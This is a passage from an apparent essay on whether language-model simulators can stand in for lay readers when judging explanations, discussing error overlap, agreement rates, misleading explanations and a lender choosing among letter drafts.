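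Nobody has shown whether simulators make the same mistakes as lay users either. Nadia concluded from the invented lender's letter that having no loans would be best. A language model might make the same mistake, because it has learned from human writing that debt is bad. Or it might answer that the letter doesn't settle the question. To find out, researchers would have to give lay users and simulators the same letter and questions, and either make both groups choose an answer every time or let both say that they can't tell.

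Similar accuracy isn't enough to justify replacing a human reader with a simulator. If each gets 70% of yes/no questions right, they could agree on as few as 40% of them. Researchers should check whether the two make the same mistakes and whether they agree about as often as two lay users do. They should also test several explanations, including some known to mislead people, to see whether each helps or misleads the simulator as it does people. A good result for one simulator may not apply to the model that replaces it, since GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.1 gained very different amounts from the same explanations.

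Without those comparisons, simulators are most useful for finding clearly bad explanations. When Chen and colleagues forced a model to justify an answer it hadn't chosen, the share of correct predictions fell from 83% to 38%. A lender would expect a much smaller difference between two sensible drafts of a letter. The lender could use several simulators to reject the worst of twenty drafts, then test the best few on loan applicants.
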